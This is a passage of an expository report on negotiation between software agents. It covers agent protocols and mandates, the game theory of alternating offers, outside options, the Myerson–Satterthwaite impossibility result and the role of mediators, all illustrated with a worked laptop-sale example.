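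This kind of escrow doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the network of computers acts as the trusted party. Torabi Dashti and Mauw report that a group can carry out a fair exchange if fewer than a third of its members are faulty, every two members have a direct channel, and messages arrive on time. Two agents on their own don't meet the first condition if one of them cheats, because half the group is then faulty.

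Reputation gives an agent a reason to keep its word when nobody can force it to. It works best when agents meet repeatedly or can find out about each other's past, but often they can do neither in the open systems where mediators are hard to find. A newcomer has no record, and an agent with a bad record may be able to return under another name. Torabi Dashti and Mauw note that it may be impossible to trace the person or company behind an electronic agent. The agents must also trust whoever collects the ratings.

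Cryptography can also replace part of a mediator's search. In *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026), the two agents first jointly compute whether the buyer's limit is at least as high as the seller's, and they learn nothing else. In the laptop sale, they would learn that a deal is possible, but not that the limits are 60 and 100. The check takes 120 milliseconds on a high-end device and raises the success rate by 8% because the agents avoid hopeless negotiations, not because they bargain better.

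Such a check would be easy to abuse if an agent could repeat it with false limits. An agent that knew the other's limit was a whole number from 1 to 128 could find it in seven attempts by halving the range each time. To counter tampering, the system runs each agent in a protected part of its processor, which sends the other side proof of the code it is running. The agents compare this proof with a public registry. They don't use a mediator, but they must trust the chip manufacturer and whoever runs the registry.

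### What current agent standards specify

A designer who wants two companies' agents to bargain can use several recent standards, though these leave much of the bargaining to the designer. The most relevant to exchanging messages is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025. More than 150 organisations had adopted it by 2026, according to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees the protocol, says it standardises four things: a card that describes an agent and how to reach it, a task, a message, and the product of a task. Offers and acceptances are not among them. The foundation's guide lists a "rejected" state in version 1.0, but that state applies to a task, not to a proposed price.

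A2A messages can carry an offer as text or structured data, so agents can haggle over A2A. But unless their designers agree on more than the standard requires, one agent may treat "84 works for us" as a binding acceptance while the other treats it as a step in the discussion. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* fills this gap by defining separate A2A messages for an offer, a counteroffer, an acceptance and a rejection, along with the order in which agents may send them. WS-Agreement, an older standard for contracts between web services, went only slightly further than A2A, with one message for an offer and one for an agreement. Vigne and colleagues found this insufficient for more complex negotiations.

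Eberhardt and Habiba compared A2A with four other current standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its own tools and data. The Universal Commerce Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol describe commercial interactions such as purchases. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides mandates, which state what an owner has authorised an agent to do, and ways to verify them.

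A mandate matters because a signature alone doesn't show that an agent may spend its owner's money. Eberhardt and Habiba found this problem in their own test system, where the component that publishes the agents' messages also holds their credentials. If an agent's credentials are missing, the component can publish a reply under its own account, which may be acceptable in a chat but not for a contract.

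The standards also leave designers to connect these pieces of evidence. Suppose the laptop's buyer has authorised its agent to pay up to 100 if the laptop comes with a warranty. The seller offers 87 with a warranty, then revises this to 84 without one, and the agent accepts. The mandate and the acceptance are both genuine, and 84 is within the limit. Unless the acceptance identifies the exact offer and the seller checks that offer against the mandate, both sides can produce valid records and still disagree about whether the buyer is bound.

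## What theory predicts when each side knows the other's preferences

Even if two agents trust that any deal they accept will go through, they still have to agree on a price. Game theorists have worked out what two perfectly rational agents would agree on if each knew the other's limit and how much the other loses from delay. Real agents seldom know this much, and the predictions are less clear-cut when limits are private. But the simpler case shows where bargaining power comes from under these rules, and how easily a small rule change can shift it from one agent to the other.

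### Delay and empty threats

The agents need a reason to settle now rather than later. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, cite a remark by John Cross that if it didn't matter to the parties when they agreed, it wouldn't matter whether they agreed. Models usually represent the loss from delay with a discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.9 per turn, a gain of 20 on the next turn is worth 18 now, and a gain of 20 two turns away is worth 16.2. A more patient agent has a higher δ.

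A prediction also needs a definition of rational play. In a Nash equilibrium, neither agent could do better by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same. Ray (2006) points out in *Binding Agreements I* that any division of the surplus can be a Nash equilibrium. In the laptop sale, where the seller's limit is 60 and the buyer's is 100, suppose the buyer's strategy is to offer 65 on every turn and refuse anything higher. The seller's best reply is to sell at 65, and because it never asks for more, the buyer never has to carry out its threat to refuse.

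If the seller asked for 66, the buyer would lose by refusing, because it would give up a gain of 34 now for a gain of 35 one turn later, which is worth only 31.5. The buyer should accept any price up to 68.50. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes empty threats such as the buyer's threat to refuse 66, because it requires the agents' strategies to be best replies to each other from every point in the game, including points that the agents never reach.

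An agent that could bind itself to refuse 66 would be playing a different game. Binmore and colleagues share Thomas Schelling's doubts that people can often make such commitments, but they consider the commitments overwhelmingly important when people can make them. A software agent might be able to make one if its opponent could inspect its code and be sure that nobody would change it.

### Working back from the last offer

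With a known deadline, one can find the subgame-perfect equilibrium by Ståhl's method of working backward from the last offer. Suppose the agents can make three offers in total, the seller makes the first, and δ is 0.9 for both.

1. On the third offer, the seller can demand the whole surplus, because the buyer gets nothing by refusing.
2. On the second offer, the buyer knows that the seller can get everything one turn later, which is worth 0.9 of the surplus now. The buyer therefore offers the seller 0.9 and keeps 0.1.
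3. On the first offer, the seller knows that the buyer can get 0.1 one turn later, which is worth 0.09 now. The seller offers the buyer 0.09 and keeps 0.91.

The surplus is 40, so the seller asks 96.40 and the buyer accepts at once. (An agent that gains equally from accepting and refusing accepts. Otherwise the proposer would have to add a tiny amount, and no offer would be quite the best one.)

The same reasoning works for any number of offers. If one more offer is allowed, the initiator's share is 1 minus 0.9 times its share in the shorter game.

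| Offers allowed | Who makes the last one | Initiator's share | Price if the seller opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initiator | 1.000 | 100.00 |
| 2 | Responder | 0.100 | 64.00 |
| 3 | Initiator | 0.910 | 96.40 |
| 4 | Responder | 0.181 | 67.24 |
| 10 | Responder | 0.343 | 73.71 |
| 11 | Initiator | 0.691 | 87.66 |
| 50 | Responder | 0.524 | 80.94 |
| 51 | Initiator | 0.529 | 81.15 |

In a short game, the outcome depends almost entirely on who makes the last offer. As noted earlier, the initiator makes it if the host sets the deadline in full rounds. The three-offer game is therefore the same as a negotiation of two full rounds.

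A longer deadline reduces this advantage much less when δ is close to 1. Over 20 full rounds, the initiator gets 0.535 of the surplus if δ is 0.9 but 0.981 if δ is 0.999. If δ is 1, so nothing is lost by waiting, the agent with the last offer gets the whole surplus, however many offers come before it. Osborne's (2018) lecture slides, *ECO2030*, work through the two-offer case, in which that agent is the responder. Software agents can exchange 20 rounds in a few seconds, so in theory a host that announces the number of rounds gives one side a large advantage, unless the agents' owners lose something else by waiting.

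### The game without a deadline

Without a deadline, there is no last offer to reason backward from. But the game looks the same every time the seller is about to propose, and likewise for the buyer. This suggests looking for an equilibrium in which each agent repeats its own offer whenever it proposes.

Let x be the initiator's share when it proposes, and y the responder's share when the responder proposes. Their discount factors are δ₁ and δ₂. A proposer should offer the other agent exactly what waiting one turn is worth to it, which gives two equations:

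1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x

Substituting the second into the first gives the initiator's share:

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, proved that this is the only division a subgame-perfect equilibrium allows. If both discount factors are 0.9, the initiator gets 0.1/0.19, or 0.526. The seller asks 81.05, leaving the buyer a gain of 18.95. If the buyer refused, it could offer 78.95 on its own turn and gain 21.05, but the delay would reduce the value of that gain to 18.95.

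Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof that no other division is possible. They looked for the highest and lowest shares a proposer could get in any equilibrium. If δ is again 0.9 for both agents, these limits are the same whichever agent proposes.

An agent that refuses an offer can get at most the whole surplus, 1, on the next turn. That is worth 0.9 now, so the agent must accept anything above 0.9, and a proposer is sure of at least 0.1. An agent that refuses an offer is therefore sure of at least 0.1 on the next turn, when it proposes. That is worth 0.09 now, so it will never accept less than 0.09, and a proposer can never get more than 0.91. Repeating the argument raises the proposer's minimum to 0.181 and then lowers its maximum to 0.837. The two limits converge on 0.526, so that is the only share a proposer can get.

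A proposer can't get around these limits by making an unacceptable offer and waiting, because the surplus would shrink and the other agent would still be guaranteed its minimum on the next turn.

The limits 1, 0.1, 0.91 and 0.181 are also the initiator's shares in the table for games with one, two, three and four offers. Binmore and colleagues explain that when the game without a deadline has only one equilibrium outcome, it must be the outcome that games with deadlines approach as the deadline gets later.

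In this equilibrium the agents agree on the first offer. They would not haggle from 105 and 65 towards 84, as they did in the earlier run of the laptop sale, because each could work out the result in advance. They lose no surplus to delay, so their deal is Pareto-efficient even without a mediator.

The proof works only for two players. Shaked also constructed a three-player game in which players take turns proposing and every division is an equilibrium once δ is at least 0.5. Rubinstein's prediction therefore doesn't extend to the stacked protocol when three or more agents use it.

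### Patience, fast turns and the Nash solution

Patience usually matters more than going first. If the seller has a discount factor of 0.9 and the buyer 0.8, the seller gets 0.2/0.28, or 0.714, of the surplus when it opens. When the buyer opens, the buyer gets 0.1/0.28, or 0.357, and the seller still gets 0.643. If the seller will accept no less than 60 and the buyer will pay no more than 100, the price falls only from 88.57 to 85.71. If both had a discount factor of 0.9, the seller would get 0.526 when it opens and 0.474 when the buyer does.

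The agent that opens has an advantage because the responder would have to wait a turn to make its own offer, so it accepts a little less than it could get by proposing. If both agents have the same discount factor per turn, δ, the initiator's share is 1/(1 + δ), which is 0.526 for a δ of 0.9, 0.5025 for 0.99 and 0.50025 for 0.999. When turns take very little time, δ is close to 1 and it hardly matters who opens.

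Differences in patience don't disappear in the same way. Suppose the factors of 0.9 and 0.8 are per day. With one offer a day the seller gets 0.714 or 0.643, depending on who opens. With one offer an hour it gets 0.681 or 0.678. As turns become faster still, both figures approach 0.679, which is the buyer's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. (The discount rate is −ln δ, here 0.105 for the seller and 0.223 for the buyer.)

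Fast turns also address an objection to Rubinstein's game. An agent that has just refused an offer would like to make its counteroffer immediately, and the game doesn't explain why it should wait. This matters little if the wait is very short.

The result also connects the protocol to an older theory, the Nash bargaining solution. John Nash proposed it in 1950 as a way to select a deal without describing how the parties bargain. It selects the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without agreement. In the laptop sale that deal is a price of 80, where the product is 20 × 20 = 400, compared with 24 × 16 = 384 at a price of 84.

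If δ is 0.9 for both agents, the seller would propose 81.05 and the buyer 78.95. At either price, one side gains 21.05 and the other 18.95, so the product of the gains is about 399. That product is highest at 80, which lies between the two proposals. If δ is 0.99, the proposals are 80.10 and 79.90, and they move closer to 80 as turns get faster.

The same argument applies when the agents bargain over several issues. In the earlier example, a price of 87 with fast delivery gives each side a gain of 23, and the product of the gains is 529. Two agents that know each other's values would therefore choose fast delivery and split the larger surplus equally. If one agent is more patient, its gain gets more weight in the product, and the solution moves in its favour.

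### A fixed cost for every turn

Delay may cost an agent a fixed amount per turn rather than a fraction of the deal, as when the owner of a language-model agent pays for every message it writes. Rubinstein also solved this version and found extreme results.

Suppose each turn of delay costs the seller 1 and the buyer 2. If the seller makes the first offer, it gets the entire surplus of 40, at a price of 100. If the buyer makes the first offer, the price is 99, and the buyer gains only the 1 that a turn of delay would cost the seller.

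To see why, suppose the seller expected to gain 20 whenever it proposed. On its own turn, the buyer would have to offer the seller only 19, since waiting costs the seller 1, and would keep 21. One turn earlier, the seller would have to offer the buyer only 19, since waiting costs the buyer 2, and would keep 21. The seller's expectation of 20 was therefore too low. The same reasoning raises 21 to 22, and so on until the seller has everything. The size of the cost difference affects only the number of steps, so the seller would get everything even if the difference were a hundredth of a cent.

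It is hard to believe anyone would give up 40 over a hundredth of a cent, and laboratory tests have given this version only limited support. The result is best read as a warning that the prediction depends heavily on the form of the delay cost.

If the two costs are equal, the calculation leaves the opening agent's expected gain unchanged at each step, so any gain from the cost of one turn to the whole surplus can be an equilibrium if both agents expect it. With a surplus of 40 and a cost of 1 each, a seller who opens could gain anything from 1 to 40. Binmore and colleagues add that some equilibria involve delay when the cost is at most a third of the surplus.

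Agents can waste part of the surplus even when they know each other's preferences. For example, suppose the seller opens by asking 100, the buyer refuses and offers 80, and the seller accepts. Each gains 19 after paying for the delay, although both would have preferred to agree on 80 at the start. The seller doesn't open at 80 because both agents expect that the buyer would then refuse and get the laptop for 60. The buyer doesn't offer less than 80 because both expect that the seller would then refuse and get 100. Both threats are credible because what the agents expect to follow each refusal is itself an equilibrium.

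### Prices in whole cents

Rubinstein's agents can divide the surplus in any proportion, but real prices have a smallest unit. Binmore and colleagues give the example of two players who divide a dollar in whole cents. If δ is above 0.99 for both, every division is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The buyer that insisted on 65 shows why. Its threat to refuse 66 was empty because waiting would have cost it 3.5, while accepting would have cost only 1. The seller could exploit the cost of delay by asking for slightly more than the buyer wanted to pay. When prices are in whole cents, the seller must ask for at least one cent more. If waiting a turn costs the buyer less than a cent, the buyer does better to refuse, so its threat is credible.

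van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989), in *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit*, calculated how large the surplus can be before this argument stops covering every division. They assumed an interest rate of 10% a year, a smallest unit of one cent and no other cost of delay.

| Time between offers | Largest surplus for which any split can be an equilibrium by this argument |
|---|---|
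| 1 day | $36.50 |
| 1 hour | $876 |
| 1 minute | about $52,600 |
| 1 second | about $3.2 million |

If the laptop's prices are in dollars, the $40 surplus is slightly too large for the argument to cover the most lopsided splits at one offer a day. At one offer an hour, every whole-cent price from $60 to $100 is an equilibrium. Agents that answer within a second are easily fast enough for the argument to cover every split in almost any consumer purchase.

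Van Damme and colleagues show that delay is also possible here. Nearly any division can be an equilibrium outcome on any turn, because if an agent departs from the expected path, play can switch, as punishment, to the equilibrium that gives that agent nothing. The exceptions are a deal in which neither side gains and a negotiation that never ends.

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this. Van Damme and colleagues consider Rubinstein's model unbalanced, because it includes one very weak effect, the interest lost in a minute, and leaves out another strong enough to cancel it. But they doubt that either effect influences how people bargain. Binmore and colleagues think Rubinstein's result usually applies, because people tend to distinguish amounts of money more finely than degrees of patience. This defence is weaker for software, because a program can easily distinguish a δ of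 0.9999998 from 1 while its prices remain in cents.

When delay substantially reduces the gains from a deal, the size of the smallest unit matters little. With δ at 0.9, the initiator's highest and lowest equilibrium gains in the laptop sale differ by less than ten cents.

A known deadline also removes most of the uncertainty, but it heavily favors the agent that makes the last offer. Van Damme and colleagues show that when turns are this fast, that agent gets all but about a cent, however many offers come before. If money were perfectly divisible, this advantage would eventually fade as the deadline moved further away, but it never fades when offers must be in whole cents.

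### Three ways to fail

So far, the agents have had nothing to gain from failing to agree. Suppose now that a nearby shop cuts its price for the same laptop from 100 to 90. The laptop is still worth 100 to the buyer, which can now gain 10 by going to the shop. By the usual definition, the buyer's reservation price falls to 90 and the surplus to 30. Whether the agents should now split the difference between 60 and 90 and agree on 75 depends on how the buyer would end up at the shop.

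In an exit, the buyer chooses to leave, and here we suppose it may do so after refusing an offer. With δ at 0.9 and the seller opening, the seller asks 81.05 if there is no shop, and the buyer gains 18.95. Adding the shop doesn't let the buyer credibly threaten to leave unless the seller comes down to 75. If the buyer refused 81.05 and went to the shop, it would gain 10, whereas making a counteroffer would be worth 18.95. The seller therefore still asks 81.05.

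If the shop charges 75, the buyer can gain 25 there and will refuse any price above 75. The seller therefore offers 75, and the buyer accepts. If the buyer refused and made a counteroffer, the lowest price the seller would accept would be 73.50. That would give the buyer 26.50 one turn later, worth 23.85 now, which is less than the 25 it gets by accepting. Economists call this the outside-option principle. An outside option changes the division only if it is worth more than the agent would get by bargaining without it, and then the agent gets exactly the value of the option.

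In a breakdown, an outside event ends the talks. At a trade fair, a visitor's phone might go out of range of the stand, or another customer might buy the last laptop. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky analysed a game in which delay does not reduce the value of a deal, but the talks end with probability p after every refusal. If p is 0.1 and both sides get nothing when the talks end this way, the prediction is the same as when δ is 0.9.

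A fallback changes the division in this game even when it is poor. Let b₁ and b₂ be the shares of the surplus that the initiator and responder get after a breakdown. Osborne gives the initiator's share for agents that don't mind risk:

x = (1 − b₂ + (1 − p)b₁) / (2 − p)

If the buyer can buy from the shop at 90, its fallback is worth 10 of the surplus of 40, so b₂ is 0.25 and b₁ is 0. When p is 0.1, the seller gets 0.395 of the surplus and the price is 75.79. As p approaches 0, the price approaches 75, the midpoint between 60 and 90.

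The shop's price matters here because every refusal carries some chance that the buyer will be forced to buy there, so a lower price makes refusing less risky for the buyer. If the buyer can instead choose whether to leave, it goes to the shop only when that is the better option, which it never is at a price of 90.

The table compares the two cases when turns are very fast and the chance of breakdown per turn is very small.

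| Shop's price | Price if the buyer can choose to leave | Price if the talks may break down |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 90 | 80 | 75 |
| 82 | 80 | 71 |
| 75 | 75 | 67.50 |
| 65 | 65 | 62.50 |

A designer who lowers the buyer's limit to 90 and programs it to aim for the midpoint, 75, is assuming that a breakdown in talks would send the buyer to the shop. If the buyer would go there only by choice, it has no theoretical reason to expect 75. Binmore and colleagues write that economists often model wage talks in a similar way, putting the workers' best outside job into the Nash solution as though it were what the workers get without agreement.

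In an impasse, the agents bargain forever without agreeing. Binmore and colleagues show that when the loss from delay is the main pressure to agree, each side's gain in the Nash solution should be measured from what it gets during an impasse. In talks during a strike, this is what the workers and the firm receive while the strike lasts, not what they could earn elsewhere.

When both time and the risk of breakdown matter, the starting point lies between the impasse and breakdown payoffs. If talks break down at a rate λ and an agent's discount rate is r, the agent's breakdown payoff is multiplied by λ/(λ + r). If the shop charges 90 and λ equals r, the buyer's fallback of 10 counts as 5, and the predicted price is 77.50.

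An impasse never occurs in the equilibrium of Rubinstein's game, but it can if agents can commit to a demand. Vincent Crawford studied bargainers who make such commitments before they know how large the penalty for backing down will be. They sometimes fail to agree, and a larger penalty does not necessarily make failure rarer.

### When an agent may leave

The outside-option principle depends on exactly when an agent can leave. In the version above, the buyer can leave only after refusing an offer from the seller. The seller therefore always has a last chance to keep the buyer, and there is one equilibrium.

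Shaked examined what happens if an agent can leave after the other refuses its offer, which lets it present an offer as final. Shaked had in mind traders who make binding deals quickly by telephone. *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) compares two rules in the laboratory. It calls a market "high-tech" if the agent that proposes can also leave after a refusal, and a "bazaar" if only the agent that responds can leave.

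Suppose the shop again charges 75, with δ at 0.9 and the seller opening, but the buyer can go there only after the seller refuses the buyer's offer. If the seller believes that the buyer would really leave, it will accept an offer of 60, since it gets nothing otherwise. Waiting a turn to make that offer would be worth 36 to the buyer, so the seller has to open at 64.

Whether the buyer would really leave depends on what both agents expect to happen if it stays. If they expect the seller's next offer to be 72.22, staying would give the buyer 27.78 one turn later. That is worth 25 now, the same as its gain at the shop, so leaving is as good as staying and the threat to leave is credible. But the seller can also open at 72.22, and the buyer will accept if both expect that refusing would gain it nothing. Every price from 64 to 72.22 is an equilibrium, depending on which expectations the agents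 share, whereas the only equilibrium price under the bazaar rule was 75.

The state machine described earlier follows the bazaar rule. Because it has no separate rejection message, an agent that leaves is always responding to an offer from the other side, except on the opening turn. In theory, adding a rejection message and letting the proposer leave on receiving it can change the price and make it impossible to predict from the agents' preferences alone.

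### A seller with two possible buyers

The shop in these examples had a fixed price, but in an open system an agent's outside option is often another agent that also bargains. The value of that option then depends on how those talks would go. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study the simplest case, a seller with one item and two possible buyers. Everyone knows both buyers' values and has the same discount factor. In each round the seller chooses a buyer, and a coin toss decides whether the seller or that buyer proposes a price. If the other refuses, a new round begins, so a round here contains a single offer.

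Suppose the seller's limit is 60 and the two buyers' limits are 100 and 90. If the agents are patient, the outside-option principle predicts that the seller will sell to the stronger buyer at about 90. The seller would get 80 by bargaining with that buyer alone, but the weaker buyer would pay up to 90. If the weaker buyer's limit were 75, its presence would make no difference and the price would be 80.

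Abreu and Manea show that this prediction is correct if the agents ignore earlier rounds. If their behaviour can depend on those rounds, any price from 80 to 100 can be an equilibrium as the agents become very patient. Some equilibria also involve costly delay or a chance of a sale to the weaker buyer.

Prices below 90 arise when the seller is too likely to return to a buyer after failing to agree with it. In one equilibrium with δ at 0.99, the seller returns to the weaker buyer with a probability of 99% and always returns to the stronger one. Whichever buyer the seller approaches is then almost certain to get the laptop eventually, so it faces little competition from the other. The seller gets an average price of only 80, as though the weaker buyer didn't exist.

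Prices above 90 depend on a threat of delay. If the stronger buyer refuses the seller's offer, the seller spends several rounds in pointless talks with the weaker buyer before returning to the stronger one. With three such rounds, the price approaches 92 as the agents become more patient, and with nine it approaches 96.36. The seller carries out the threat because the agents all expect the price to fall to about 90 if it returns early.

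Abreu and Manea propose two conditions that exclude these cases:

- A failed negotiation with a buyer must not greatly increase that buyer's chance of getting the item relative to its rival's. This rules out extreme loyalty and ensures that patient sellers get at least the predicted price.
- The seller must not do so well after a failed negotiation that the failure makes up for the delay. This rules out talks that the seller hopes will fail.

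When both conditions hold, the price again approaches the predicted one as the agents become more patient. In the example with limits of 100 and 90, neither condition is enough alone. Abreu and Manea find both plausible but don't insist on them, and suggest that researchers decide which ones suit a particular market. Two programs that keep no record of earlier rounds would satisfy both automatically, but an agent that changes its plans based on which buyers refused it might not.

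The range of prices also depends on who chooses the seller's partner. Abreu and Manea compare their results with a market that matches the seller with one of the two buyers at random in every round. If the weaker buyer's limit is below 80, every equilibrium between sufficiently patient agents in this market gives a price of about 80, because the seller can't choose to avoid the stronger buyer. With limits of 100 and 90, prices close to 100 remain possible, as do prices of about 88.60, which is below the weaker buyer's limit, but patient sellers can't get less than about 85. If both buyers have a limit of 90, the only outcome under random matching is a price close to 90, while a seller that chooses its own partner might get as little as 75.

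## What theory predicts when preferences and deadlines are private

The predictions so far assumed that each agent knew the other's limit and how much the other lost by waiting. An agent without this information has to learn it from the other's behaviour, and the other has good reason to mislead it. For example, the laptop's buyer would like the seller to think the buyer's limit is 80 when it is 100. If the seller believes this, the buyer pays less, but if the buyer pretends its limit is too low, the sale may fail.

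### Why some good deals must fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this problem has no complete solution. Whatever the rules of bargaining, two agents with private limits will sometimes miss a deal that would have benefited both. The theorem assumes that:

- one seller and one buyer bargain over a single item, and each knows only its own limit;
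- the two limits are independent, and each could lie anywhere in a known range;
- the ranges overlap, so the agents can't be sure in advance that a deal is possible;
- the agents care only about their average gain in money and don't mind risk;
- neither agent takes part if it expects to lose by it, and nobody else contributes money.

Suppose that each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150, and that both agents report their limits to a machine. If the buyer's reported limit is higher, they trade. The buyer pays the seller's reported limit, and the seller receives the buyer's. Neither can get a better price by lying, because its price depends only on the other's report. But if the seller's limit is 60 and the buyer's is 100, the buyer pays 60 and the seller receives 100, so someone else has to supply the remaining 40.

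The machine could try to cover the shortfall with an entry fee. However, a seller with a limit of 150 has no chance of a sale and would refuse to pay, as would a buyer with a limit of 50. The machine can't exempt only these agents because it can't identify them. Other schemes have the same problem. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) show in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* that any honest scheme that completes every worthwhile deal gives the agents the same expected gains as this one, apart from a fixed fee or payment.

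Let F₁(t) and F₂(t) be the chances that the seller's and buyer's limits are below t. The smallest subsidy that would make every worthwhile deal possible is

∫ (1 − F₂(t)) F₁(t) dt,

taken from the buyer's lowest possible limit to the seller's highest. In the example this comes to 16.67 per pair of agents. That is also the average gain from trade per pair, so the subsidy would cost as much as all the deals are worth.

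The theorem applies to bargaining with or without a mediator because of the revelation principle. For any bargaining game and any equilibrium of it, one could build a machine that asks both agents for their limits and then plays the equilibrium strategies for them. An agent could gain by lying to the machine only if it could have gained by playing differently in the original game, and in equilibrium it couldn't. Therefore, if no machine can achieve a result without giving agents a reason to lie, no equilibrium of any bargaining procedure can achieve it either, whether the procedure uses alternating offers, a mediator or something else.

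Ausubel and colleagues explain that if both agents discount the future at the same rate, a deal delayed until half its value has gone counts the same as a deal with a 50% chance of happening. So the agents can't avoid losing some of the surplus, whether they lose it by agreeing late or by failing to agree.

The assumptions matter. If the seller's limit is certain to be below 70 and the buyer's above 80, a fixed price of 75 always works. A fixed price also works if the agents know each other's limits and are unsure only about each other's patience. Ausubel and colleagues also mention cases in which the two limits are correlated, or in which joint owners don't know in advance which of them will buy the other out. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that an item's value to an agent doesn't depend on how much money the agent has. In a later version, they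 find that trade can be efficient if the parties dislike risk enough or if their wealth affects their choices enough. This is more likely to help people selling a house than programs selling a laptop.

### The best that any rule can do

Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out which rule captures the most of the possible gains. In the example, the agents should trade only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 25, a quarter of the range. This rule captures 84% of the gains. It misses nearly half the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones.

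The table compares it with some alternatives for the same range of limits.

| Rule | Pairs that trade | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever both can gain (needs a subsidy) | 50% | 100% |
| Trade if the gain is at least 25 | 28% | 84% |
| Trade at a fixed price of 100 if both are willing | 25% | 75% |
| Trade through a broker that maximizes its own profit | 12.5% | 50% |

The fixed price does surprisingly well for such a simple mechanism. McAfee's *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (2007) shows that a fixed price can capture at least half the possible gains when the seller's median limit is below the buyer's. The broker does worst because it keeps a margin. It completes a deal only if the gain is at least 50, so the seller with a limit of 60 and the buyer with a limit of 100 would not trade.

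Two agents can achieve the 84% in a one-shot game described by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson. Both name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise they don't trade. On a scale from 0 to 1, a seller with limit s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with limit b bids 2b/3 + 1/12. In the laptop sale, the seller asks 81.67, the buyer bids 91.67, and they trade at 86.67.

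Now suppose the buyer's limit is 80. It bids 78.33, below the seller's ask of 81.67, so there is no trade. But each agent can work out the other's limit from the other's bid or ask. Both now know that a price of 70 would leave each of them 10 better off, but the rule requires them to leave without trading.

This happens to 7 pairs in 32. In addition, 7 pairs in 16 include an agent that knows before the game starts that it won't trade, such as a seller with a limit above 125. That agent loses nothing by proposing different rules. Without a mediator, the two agents would probably start talking again in either case. If they expect to, they have less reason to make their best offers the first time, and the strategies that produced the 84% are no longer an equilibrium.

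### What a mediator could add

A mediator cannot exceed the 84% in this example without bringing in outside money, but it can add commitment. It can take one sealed price from each agent, announce only whether they have a deal, and refuse to run the process again. If there is no deal, the agents would know less about each other than if they had seen the prices. They could still contact each other directly, though, so the refusal works only if the mediator controls the channel between them or the agents have bound themselves to stop.

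A mediator can also hide concessions. In direct bargaining, an agent that offers to compromise gives up part of the surplus and shows that it is weak. In *Mediation*, Jarque, Ponsatí and Sakovics model a mediator to whom each agent privately reports the price it would accept. An agent may concede further at any time but can't withdraw a concession. The mediator says nothing until the two positions are compatible, and then announces the deal.

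This makes compromise possible in equilibrium, provided that agents unable to concede anything aren't too common. In a version with three possible prices and no mediator, agents that respond only to current offers and beliefs each hold out for their favourite extreme price until one gives in. The mediator doesn't guarantee an improvement, because agents can ignore the chance to compromise and this waiting contest remains an equilibrium. In the researchers' calculations for evenly spread limits, the contest was the least efficient outcome. Among the other equilibria, those that used more intermediate prices were less efficient, so a single compromise price was better than many.

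Ausubel and colleagues report that, in principle, two agents making alternating offers can come arbitrarily close to the result of the best mediator when limits are evenly spread. In these equilibria, the agents never formally walk away, but prices move so slowly that a deal with a small surplus comes too late to be worth much. Jarque and colleagues doubt that bargainers commonly use such strategies. In other equilibria, hardly anyone trades when offers are frequent. A seller with a low limit has an incentive to pose as one with a high limit, and only an extremely long wait for sellers with high limits prevents this.

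The theorem therefore puts an upper bound on what alternating offers can achieve, but it does not predict how close the agents will get to that bound. A mediator's advantage is that it makes a good outcome easier to reach and maintain.

### When only the buyer's limit is private

The process is easier to follow if only one side has private information. Suppose everyone knows that the seller's limit is 60. The buyer's limit is 100 with a probability of 70% and 80 otherwise, and δ is 0.9 per turn. A deal is certain to be worthwhile, so the theorem doesn't rule out an efficient outcome.

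If only the seller may make offers, it asks 82 and then 80. A buyer with a limit of 100 accepts 82, because a gain of 18 now is as good as a gain of 20 one turn later. A buyer with a limit of 80 refuses 82 and waits. Its refusal shows that its limit is low, because a buyer with more to gain loses more by waiting.

Ausubel and colleagues report that letting the buyer make offers too slows agreement, even though the buyer can then say more. Ausubel and Deneckere proved this for alternating offers with two possible buyers. The table applies both solutions to the laptop.

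| Turn | Only the seller makes offers | Alternating offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seller asks 82; 70% chance of a deal | Seller asks 77.75; 40% chance of a deal |
| 2 | Seller asks 80; buyer accepts if it hasn't already | Buyer makes an offer that it knows the seller will refuse |
| 3 | | Seller asks 72.53; a further 30% chance of a deal |
| 4 | | Buyer offers 69.47 and the seller accepts |

Delay destroys 1.8% of the expected surplus when only the seller makes offers and 11.5% when the agents alternate. The buyer still prefers to alternate, because it pays less. If the buyer made all the offers, it would immediately offer 60, the seller would accept, and no surplus would be lost. Efficiency therefore doesn't rise steadily as the better-informed side gains bargaining power.

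The buyer's unserious offer on turn 2 is rational. If a buyer with a limit of 100 made a serious offer that revealed its limit, the seller would hold out for the price that Rubinstein's formula gives, 78.95 on the buyer's turn. The buyer does better by revealing nothing useful and paying 72.53 one turn later, even allowing for the delay. Ausubel and colleagues compare the buyer's position to the right to remain silent, since anything it says can be used against it.

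These talks end within six turns, however confident the seller is that the buyer's limit is 100, because a seller in alternating offers can't get more than it would from a buyer whose limit it knew to be 100. When only the seller makes offers, the number of turns grows without bound as the seller becomes more confident.

For any given mix of buyers, the number of turns also has an upper limit that doesn't depend on δ. If the agents take a second per turn, bargaining therefore ends in seconds and almost nothing is lost to delay. This is a version of the Coase conjecture, the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a monopolist able to change its price quickly would lose its power to charge a high one. Long delays between fast software agents then need another explanation. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) proposes that they can arise when an agent doesn't remember its own past actions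 or know how long the talks have lasted. A program that restarts without its records could have this problem.

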